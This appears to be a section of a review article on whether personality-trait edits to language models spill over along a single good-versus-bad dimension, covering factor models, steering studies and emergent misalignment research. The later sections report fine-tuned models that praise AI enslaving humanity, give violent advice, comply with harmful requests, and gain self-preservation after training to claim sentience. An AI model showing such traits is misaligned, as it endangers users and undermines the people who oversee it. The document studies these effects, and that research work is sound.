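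Spillover between two traits can be unequal in the two directions even though their correlation is symmetric. Raising Extraversion by one unit raises Agreeableness by 1.60, while raising Agreeableness by one unit raises Extraversion by only .63. Extraversion depends less on the factor, so the factor has to move further to raise it by one unit. For edits like those in the table, the one-factor model predicts equal spillover only between traits with equally strong loadings. Hunter and colleagues instead tested a forecast of equal spillover in both directions.

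Reversing an edit should reverse its spillover. Drift, meaning change that appears whatever trait an edit targets, would break this pattern. For example, raising Neuroticism might lower Agreeableness by 0.9, while lowering Neuroticism by the same amount raises Agreeableness by only 0.1. The average of the two changes, −0.4, estimates drift, and the remaining 0.5 in each direction is spillover that depends on the edit.

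Hunter and colleagues estimate drift in a trait by averaging the spillover onto it from edits to all the other traits. If most of those edits push toward desirable traits, a common factor can look like drift. In the table, the other four edits raise Agreeableness by .70 on average, although there is no drift. They also fine-tuned models on data meant to bring out no particular trait, which avoids this problem.

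An edit toward a good trait should not raise a harmful one. If Agreeableness has a loading of .8 and hostility a loading of −.6, raising Agreeableness by one unit through the common factor lowers hostility by .75, while raising only the part specific to Agreeableness leaves hostility unchanged. The exception is an edit that raises the specific part but lowers the common factor, as training on examples of a friendly liar might. If the factor falls by 0.5, the specific part must rise by 1.4 for Agreeableness to gain one unit, and hostility rises by 0.3. The untargeted traits would still change in proportion to their loadings, but improving one trait would no longer make the model better overall.

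Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering should all produce the same pattern, differing only in size. This prediction assumes that the loadings stay fixed. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* states this assumption explicitly when it uses interventions to choose between models with hidden variables. Fine-tuning could violate the assumption by changing how the traits depend on the factor. Different patterns would therefore be evidence against a single dimension that stays the same under every edit, but not necessarily against a common factor in the original model.

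Spillover could also arise without a common factor. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* describes network models, in which correlated abilities influence one another directly, sometimes in only one direction. In a language model, anxiety might lead to hesitant answers that seem less extraverted, but making the model more reserved would not necessarily make it anxious. The pattern of spillover would then depend on which trait the researchers edited, and the rows would generally not be multiples of one another.

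### Less room to improve than to decline

Aligned models often start near the desirable end of the scale, and this ceiling effect limits how much an edit can improve their scores. GPT-5's average Conscientiousness score of 4.69, for example, can rise by at most 0.31 points but fall by up to 3.69. For Neuroticism, the same limit applies at the bottom of the scale.

Even an edit that stays within the scale can have uneven effects. Suppose the score depends on an unlimited hidden level *x*:

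score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A score of 4.69 corresponds to an *x* of about 2.48. Equal shifts in *x* then give these scores:

| Change in *x* | Score after moving up | Score after moving down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.98 | 2.49 |

The larger shift raises the score by only 0.29 points when positive but lowers it by 2.20 when negative. A researcher who looks only at the scores might conclude that only bad edits spread, or mistake the difference for drift. Unequal starting points can also distort the ratios between traits, so the rows of the spillover table may not look proportional even if one factor is responsible.

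Hunter and colleagues reduce this problem by converting their 0–100 scores to log odds, which stretches the ends of the scale:

log odds = ln((score + 0.5) / (100.5 − score))

On this scale, going from 99 to 100 counts as much as going from 50 to about 75. The conversion makes real changes near the ends easier to see, but it also magnifies the judge's small errors there. It can't recover differences between responses that all score exactly 100. When testing whether spillover is symmetric, the researchers therefore ignore near-zero effects on traits whose starting scores are mostly within five points of either end.

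### If the dimension exists only in questionnaire answers

The common factor might reflect only how models answer questionnaires. Editing one trait could then change how favorably a model describes itself on every trait without changing how it behaves. The predicted spillover would appear in self-reports but not in tests of behavior.

Prompting a model to change a trait can affect its self-reports more than its behavior. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona clearly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on a behavioral task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found that personas changed self-reports without matching changes in behavior. However, a task may miss a change because it measures the trait poorly, and fine-tuning may affect behavior more than a persona does.

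Giving the model the same carefully chosen items before and after the edit would help tell the cases apart. The table shows how raw answers to Agreeableness items should change after an edit that raises Neuroticism:

| What the edit changes | Flattering item, forward-keyed | Neutral item, forward-keyed | Unflattering item, reverse-keyed | Agreeable behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits, through the common factor | falls | falls | rises | falls |
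| Only how favorably the model answers | falls | no change | rises | no change |
| Only how readily the model agrees | rises | rises | rises | no change |
| Only the own part of Neuroticism | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The neutral items are the most informative because they measure Agreeableness, but the answers do little to make the model look good or bad. Answers to these items also tend to start nearer the middle of the scale, which leaves room to move in both directions. Researchers could choose the items using desirability ratings like those in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, although those raters judged how desirable each statement was for an adult rather than an AI assistant.

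The method that Meyer and colleagues used to separate trait from bias also works on changes in scores. If answers to forward-keyed items rise by 0.6 points and raw answers to reverse-keyed items rise by 0.2, the trait has risen by (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 and the tendency to agree by (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The forward-keyed items alone would give a trait change of 0.6, three times as large.

Halo effects can also bias behavior scores. An AI judge may rate an answer as careless because it is rude, which would look like spillover from Agreeableness to Conscientiousness. A second AI judge might have the same bias, so agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. Objective measures, such as whether the model completed every step of a task, would be more convincing.

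## What happened when single traits were edited

Two kinds of experiment bear on these predictions. In one, researchers edit a single trait and measure many others. In the other, they train a model on one narrow form of bad behavior and check how far it spreads. Hunter and colleagues published the largest trait-editing experiment in October 2026.

### Twenty-four traits and four ways of editing them

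Only two of the 24 traits, Agreeableness and Neuroticism, belong to the Big Five. The others range from narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to cooperation, honesty-humility and rule-based ethics. Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation
- eight sample answers in the prompt
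- supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers
- reinforcement learning, with an AI judge's score for the trait as the reward

The researchers edited Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, although they did not use every method on every model. For seven traits, they also used supervised fine-tuning to lower the trait. An AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, then scored the edited models' written answers on all 24 traits. A second AI judge scored a sample of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of .92 with the first judge's, but both judges could share a halo effect. The researchers reduced this risk by removing or rewriting questions whose sample answers also differed on several other traits.

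In the median run, the other traits changed on average by 0.27 times as much as the target trait. If edits worked entirely through one common factor, spillover would be much larger. In the table of predicted spillover, for example, it averages about as much as the change in the target. The loadings in that table were invented, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a typical edit mostly changes the part specific to its target. The 0.27 also includes drift and random error, so not all of it is due to a common factor.

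The study provides little evidence about fine-tuning on Big Five traits because the researchers excluded edits that barely changed the trait they targeted. These included supervised fine-tuning toward Neuroticism in all three models and toward Agreeableness in the two aligned ones. Aligned models may already be so agreeable that 50 more examples make little difference.

### What predicts the spillover

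Hunter and colleagues then tested ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the observed changes. A correlation of 1 means the forecast put all the changes in the right order.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | .71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | .58 |
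| Drift, the average effect of edits to other traits | .58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment, without a theory to follow | about .35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | .34 |
| Correlations between human traits | .32 |
| Symmetry, the spillover in the reverse direction | .18 |

Different models respond similarly to the same fine-tuning, but this may be partly because they train on the same sample answers. An answer written to show narcissism also has a certain tone and length, which every model trained on it can learn.

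Claude matched each trait to its closest human counterpart and predicted spillover from how strongly the counterparts correlate in people. This forecast did no better than Claude's unaided judgment. It improved to .41 for the pairs with the strongest human correlations.

A single dimension with fixed loadings should produce the same pattern under every method. The patterns from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning correlated only moderately (.42), which is evidence against such a dimension. However, the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so random error probably lowered all the correlations.

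Symmetry predicted spillover much better for reinforcement learning, at .56. If two traits share a common factor, training either one should change the other in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. With supervised fine-tuning, the directions often didn't match. Training toward honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training toward narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged (−0.08). Both changes are in standard deviations of the trait's scores across individual answers, on the log-odds scale.

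Even among bad traits, training toward one did not always raise another by much. Training toward spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training toward power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Reinforcement learning may have more symmetric effects because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's, including their incidental features. The study didn't test this explanation.

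### Drift toward the base model

Drift predicted spillover better than the human correlations did, so much of what happens to a trait doesn't depend on which other trait the researchers edit. This table shows three of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B after supervised fine-tuning:

| Tendency | Average over edits to other traits | Fine-tuning on neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
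| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at .88 with the difference between the base model and Qwen3.5-9B, and still at .72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that post-training gave the model. If post-training also created the model's favorable profile, an edit could make the model look worse on many traits unrelated to the one it targeted.

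Neutral data produced only a fifth to a third of the drift in the table. The rest may partly reflect which edits succeeded. In Qwen3.5-9B, supervised fine-tuning failed for four of the seven clearly desirable traits, including Agreeableness and caring about the user. The successful edits included only three toward clearly desirable traits but nine toward undesirable ones such as narcissism and spitefulness. With this imbalance, a common evaluative factor could look like drift. Neutral data might also change a model less. Averaging equal numbers of desirable and undesirable edits would help separate these explanations.

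### Training on cooperation

An edit that works through a good-versus-bad dimension should not improve one trait and worsen others. Yet supervised fine-tuning on cooperation had these average effects across the three models:

| Tendency | Change |
|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Cares about the user | −0.52 |

The forecast from human traits had the wrong sign for all four, as would a forecast from a single evaluative dimension. Besides the cooperation case, training toward virtue ethics, which bases moral judgments on good character, raised spitefulness by 0.56. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

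Drift could explain part of the cooperation result. All four side effects are undesirable, as they would be if training raised only the part specific to cooperation while drift made everything else worse. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift alone raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. But the cooperation edit raised harmful compliance more than any other benign edit, so drift probably isn't the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that learns to go along with others also goes along with harmful requests, although this wouldn't explain why it became more punitive.

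### Three factors and the effect of rotation

For their factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues kept the 19 traits closest to human personality and treated the 73 to 89 edited versions of each model as respondents. They found three factors, which were very similar in all three models.

| Factor | Traits with the main loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | narcissism (.86), claiming superintelligence (.85), risk affinity (.83), power-seeking (.81), sycophancy (.73) |
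| Warmth | Agreeableness (.88), caring about the user (.83), punitiveness (−.68), caring about animals (.59), spitefulness (−.44), Neuroticism (−.43) |
| Principle | honesty-humility (.92), cooperation (.78), rule-based ethics (.75) |

The factor names are shorthand for the traits with the highest loadings. Warmth comes closest to a general evaluative factor, because it has kind traits at one end and spitefulness and Neuroticism at the other. But its link with Neuroticism is weak, and in one of the three models Neuroticism loaded more strongly on another factor. Grandiosity contains mostly undesirable traits, as one end of an evaluative dimension would, yet punitiveness and spitefulness belong mainly to warmth. All the traits that load strongly on principle are desirable. Training on cooperation raised a trait from the principle factor and lowered two from the warmth factor. This is not what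 we would expect if one dimension were responsible for everything, because warmth and principle would then rise together as grandiosity fell.

The factors may be separate partly because of the method. Like Contreras, the researchers rotated their factors, which can divide a general factor among several smaller ones. They used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading toward either zero or its maximum.

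As an invented example, take three equally large groups of traits. Every trait has a loading of .60 on a general factor and .58 on a factor for its own group. The same correlations then look very different before and after rotation:

| Share of variance | Before rotation | After varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 47% | 23% |
| Factor 2 | 11% | 23% |
| Factor 3 | 11% | 23% |

After rotation, each trait loads about .79 on one factor and .20 on each of the other two. Any two traits from different groups still correlate at .36, but a reader who sees only the main loadings would find three separate factors and no sign of a general one.

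In the actual study, the main loadings account for about 47% of the variance and the three factors together account for about half, so the other loadings must be small, probably between .1 and .2 on average. As the example shows, loadings of this size could still hide a general factor if they all pointed in the evaluative direction. Hunter and colleagues report only the rotated solution, but they have released their data, so other researchers could check how large the first factor is before rotation.

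Two other choices could hide a common dimension. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each method's average spillover. This prevents differences between methods from creating correlations, but it also removes any general decline that a method causes. The analysis also included each edit's effect on the trait it targeted, which was typically about four times as large as its effect on other traits. These large, isolated changes weaken the correlations between traits.

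There is some evidence for fewer factors. A comparison with random data supported three or four factors with all methods pooled, but only one or two with only supervised fine-tuning that raised a trait. That smaller analysis had just 14 to 18 edited versions per model, too few to detect weaker factors reliably.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues looked for the dimension inside a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base toward 24 traits and recorded how each edit shifted its activations on neutral prompts. If the edits acted along one good-versus-bad dimension, good and bad traits should have shifted the activations in opposite directions. Instead, all 276 pairs of shifts pointed at least partly in the same direction, and a shared component made up about half the length of each shift. Even after the researchers removed this component, shifts toward opposite traits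 were no more opposed than random pairs. The shared component can't be a loss of alignment, because the model was a base model, but it may reflect learning to answer questions.

### Steering the Big Five one at a time

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, used activation steering to edit each of the Big Five traits. For every trait, they had a model write 500 statements as a person who has the trait and 500 as a person who lacks it. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as a steering direction. Adding more of this direction while a model wrote its answers strengthened the edit.

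Thirteen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered open-ended questions about everyday situations at ten steering strengths, from zero to the strongest effective setting. Blas and colleagues then checked whether pairs of traits moved as the human stability and plasticity factors predict. A pair counted as a match only if the sign was right in all four tests (steering toward and away from each trait).

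| Pair | Expected movement | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and Conscientiousness | together | 10 |
| Agreeableness and Neuroticism | opposite | 9 |
| Extraversion and Openness | together | 4 |
| Conscientiousness and Neuroticism | opposite | 1 |

If the signs were random, about one model in 16 would match, so the links with Agreeableness are unlikely to be due to chance. But no model matched on all four pairs. A single evaluative dimension predicts the same four signs, so this result also counts against such a dimension.

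The weak link between Conscientiousness and Neuroticism is the most informative. If Agreeableness moves with Conscientiousness and against Neuroticism because of one common factor, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism must also move in opposite directions. Four models showed both links with Agreeableness but not this third one. Perhaps steering toward Conscientiousness makes a model's answers sound so careful that they seem worried. However, the criterion is strict, since one wrong sign out of four rules out a match, and a few models lacked usable data for this pair.

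The paper also reports a measure called leakage, which it describes as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target. But the formula averages correlations, ignoring their signs at the last step, so it doesn't give the size of the movement. If steering raised Openness from 3 to 5 while Extraversion rose from 3.00 to 3.09, each in equal steps, the correlation would be 1 even though Extraversion had hardly changed.

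The correlations are even harder to interpret because Blas and colleagues kept only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation with steering strength. Any two such trends from the same edit must correlate at .5 or more, ignoring the sign. Leakage can fall below .5 only because the formula first averages the correlations for steering toward and away from the target. If Extraversion rises whichever way the researchers steer Openness, one correlation is positive and the other negative, and they largely cancel. A low value can therefore reflect drift, in which a trait changes a lot but in the same direction under both edits.

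The same caution applies to *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports much stronger correlations. When the researchers changed Extraversion, Openness correlated at .94 with Extraversion and at −.96 with Neuroticism. The paper compares these correlations with .43 and −.17 in people. The signs fit a good-versus-bad dimension, but any two scores that change steadily as an edit gets stronger will correlate at close to 1 or −1, even if one of them changes very little. The human correlations describe differences between people, so they are not comparable with the model's.

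Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked at social skills instead of the other Big Five traits. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that usually have a clear meaning. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter model with one feature per trait. Each edit except the one for Conscientiousness had mixed effects:

| Edit | Improved | Declined |
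|---|---|---|
| More Agreeableness | anger management, ethical competence | acting on its own behalf |
| More Extraversion | teamwork, expressiveness | attention to detail |
| More Openness | creativity, adaptability | managing responsibilities |
| More Neuroticism | creativity, slightly | pursuing goals, following rules |

These trade-offs resemble findings about people, and a single evaluative dimension would not produce them. But Zhang and colleagues chose features that each clearly represented one trait, so their edits were likely to change what is specific to that trait and leave a common factor unchanged.

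Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also found a separate direction for each Big Five trait inside a model. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and calculated which direction in its activations best predicted each trait score. The five directions were nearly perpendicular. This does not show that steering one trait leaves the others unchanged, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions can be nearly perpendicular even if the traits they predict are correlated. The researchers tested steering only on Extraversion, where it changed which self-descriptions the model chose but had little visible effect on its open-ended answers.

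Other studies have not measured the side effects. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steered each trait separately and left the effect on the other four to future work. The best test of the one-factor predictions would be a table showing how much each edit changes each of the five traits. Blas and colleagues scored all five traits at every steering strength, so their results should be enough to make one.

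### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for a good-versus-bad dimension comes from training models on one bad behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and, according to Nature Asia, also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

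The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% comes from eight selected questions and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

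In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used training data that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the misalignment spreads when the data gives no innocent reason for the flawed code. In terms of the one-factor model, both kinds of training changed the specific habit of writing insecure code, but only training without such a reason also moved the common factor.

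This does not yet show that the Big Five share one dimension. The questions tested for harmful answers, not for whether the model became less organized or more anxious. Most answers also remained acceptable, even on the eight selected questions.

### Why narrow training spreads

Most recent explanations involve personas that the model can already represent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes evidence that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. Becoming generally misaligned seems to be more stable and to give a lower training error than learning one narrow bad habit.

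Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Results were similar across four unrelated subject areas, including code.

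Removing this part of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that this part can cause broad misalignment, at least in this model. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't separate broad misalignment from the narrow behavior. This part also had several dimensions, and the prompts contrasted recklessness with caution, which is only one way of being bad or good.

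In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found several relevant features in four other models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened others related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The features were most active on web pages about villains and domination. These results fit the idea that misalignment involves several bad personas at least as well as the idea that it involves a single bad direction.

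*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that these explanations rely too heavily on complicated, subjectively defined changes to a model's internal representations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) still described the cause as contested, partly because researchers had tested competing explanations on different models and data.

### One kind of bad behavior or several

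If harmful training moved every model along the same dimension, the amount of bad behavior in one area should predict the amount in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found this pattern for unsafe advice. They trained five models on unsafe medical answers, varying the training settings, and then asked the models about do-it-yourself projects. After a transformation that stretches the ends of the percentage scale, a single straight line relating the rates of unsafe advice in the two areas explained 97% of the variation.

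The slope changed when the researchers trained only a few layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text. For the same increase in unsafe medical advice, unsafe do-it-yourself advice increased more when they trained only the first three layers (slope .63) than when they trained only the last three (.37). This difference doesn't fit a common factor with the same loadings under every edit. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behavior appeared almost as often in new areas as in the original one. Both results concern one trait in different settings, so they don't show whether unsafe models also become sycophantic.

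Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful data sets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They left out questions from the same subject area as the training data and compared the results with models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment on the original eight questions could differ widely in which behaviors got worse. For example, one might become more deceptive while another gave more dangerous advice.

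If a single dimension explained the behaviors, models with the same overall rate would have similar profiles, apart from random error and variation specific to each behavior. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per data set, so some of the differences between profiles may be random. But they used about 400 questions per behavior, so a few unusual questions are unlikely to explain the differences.
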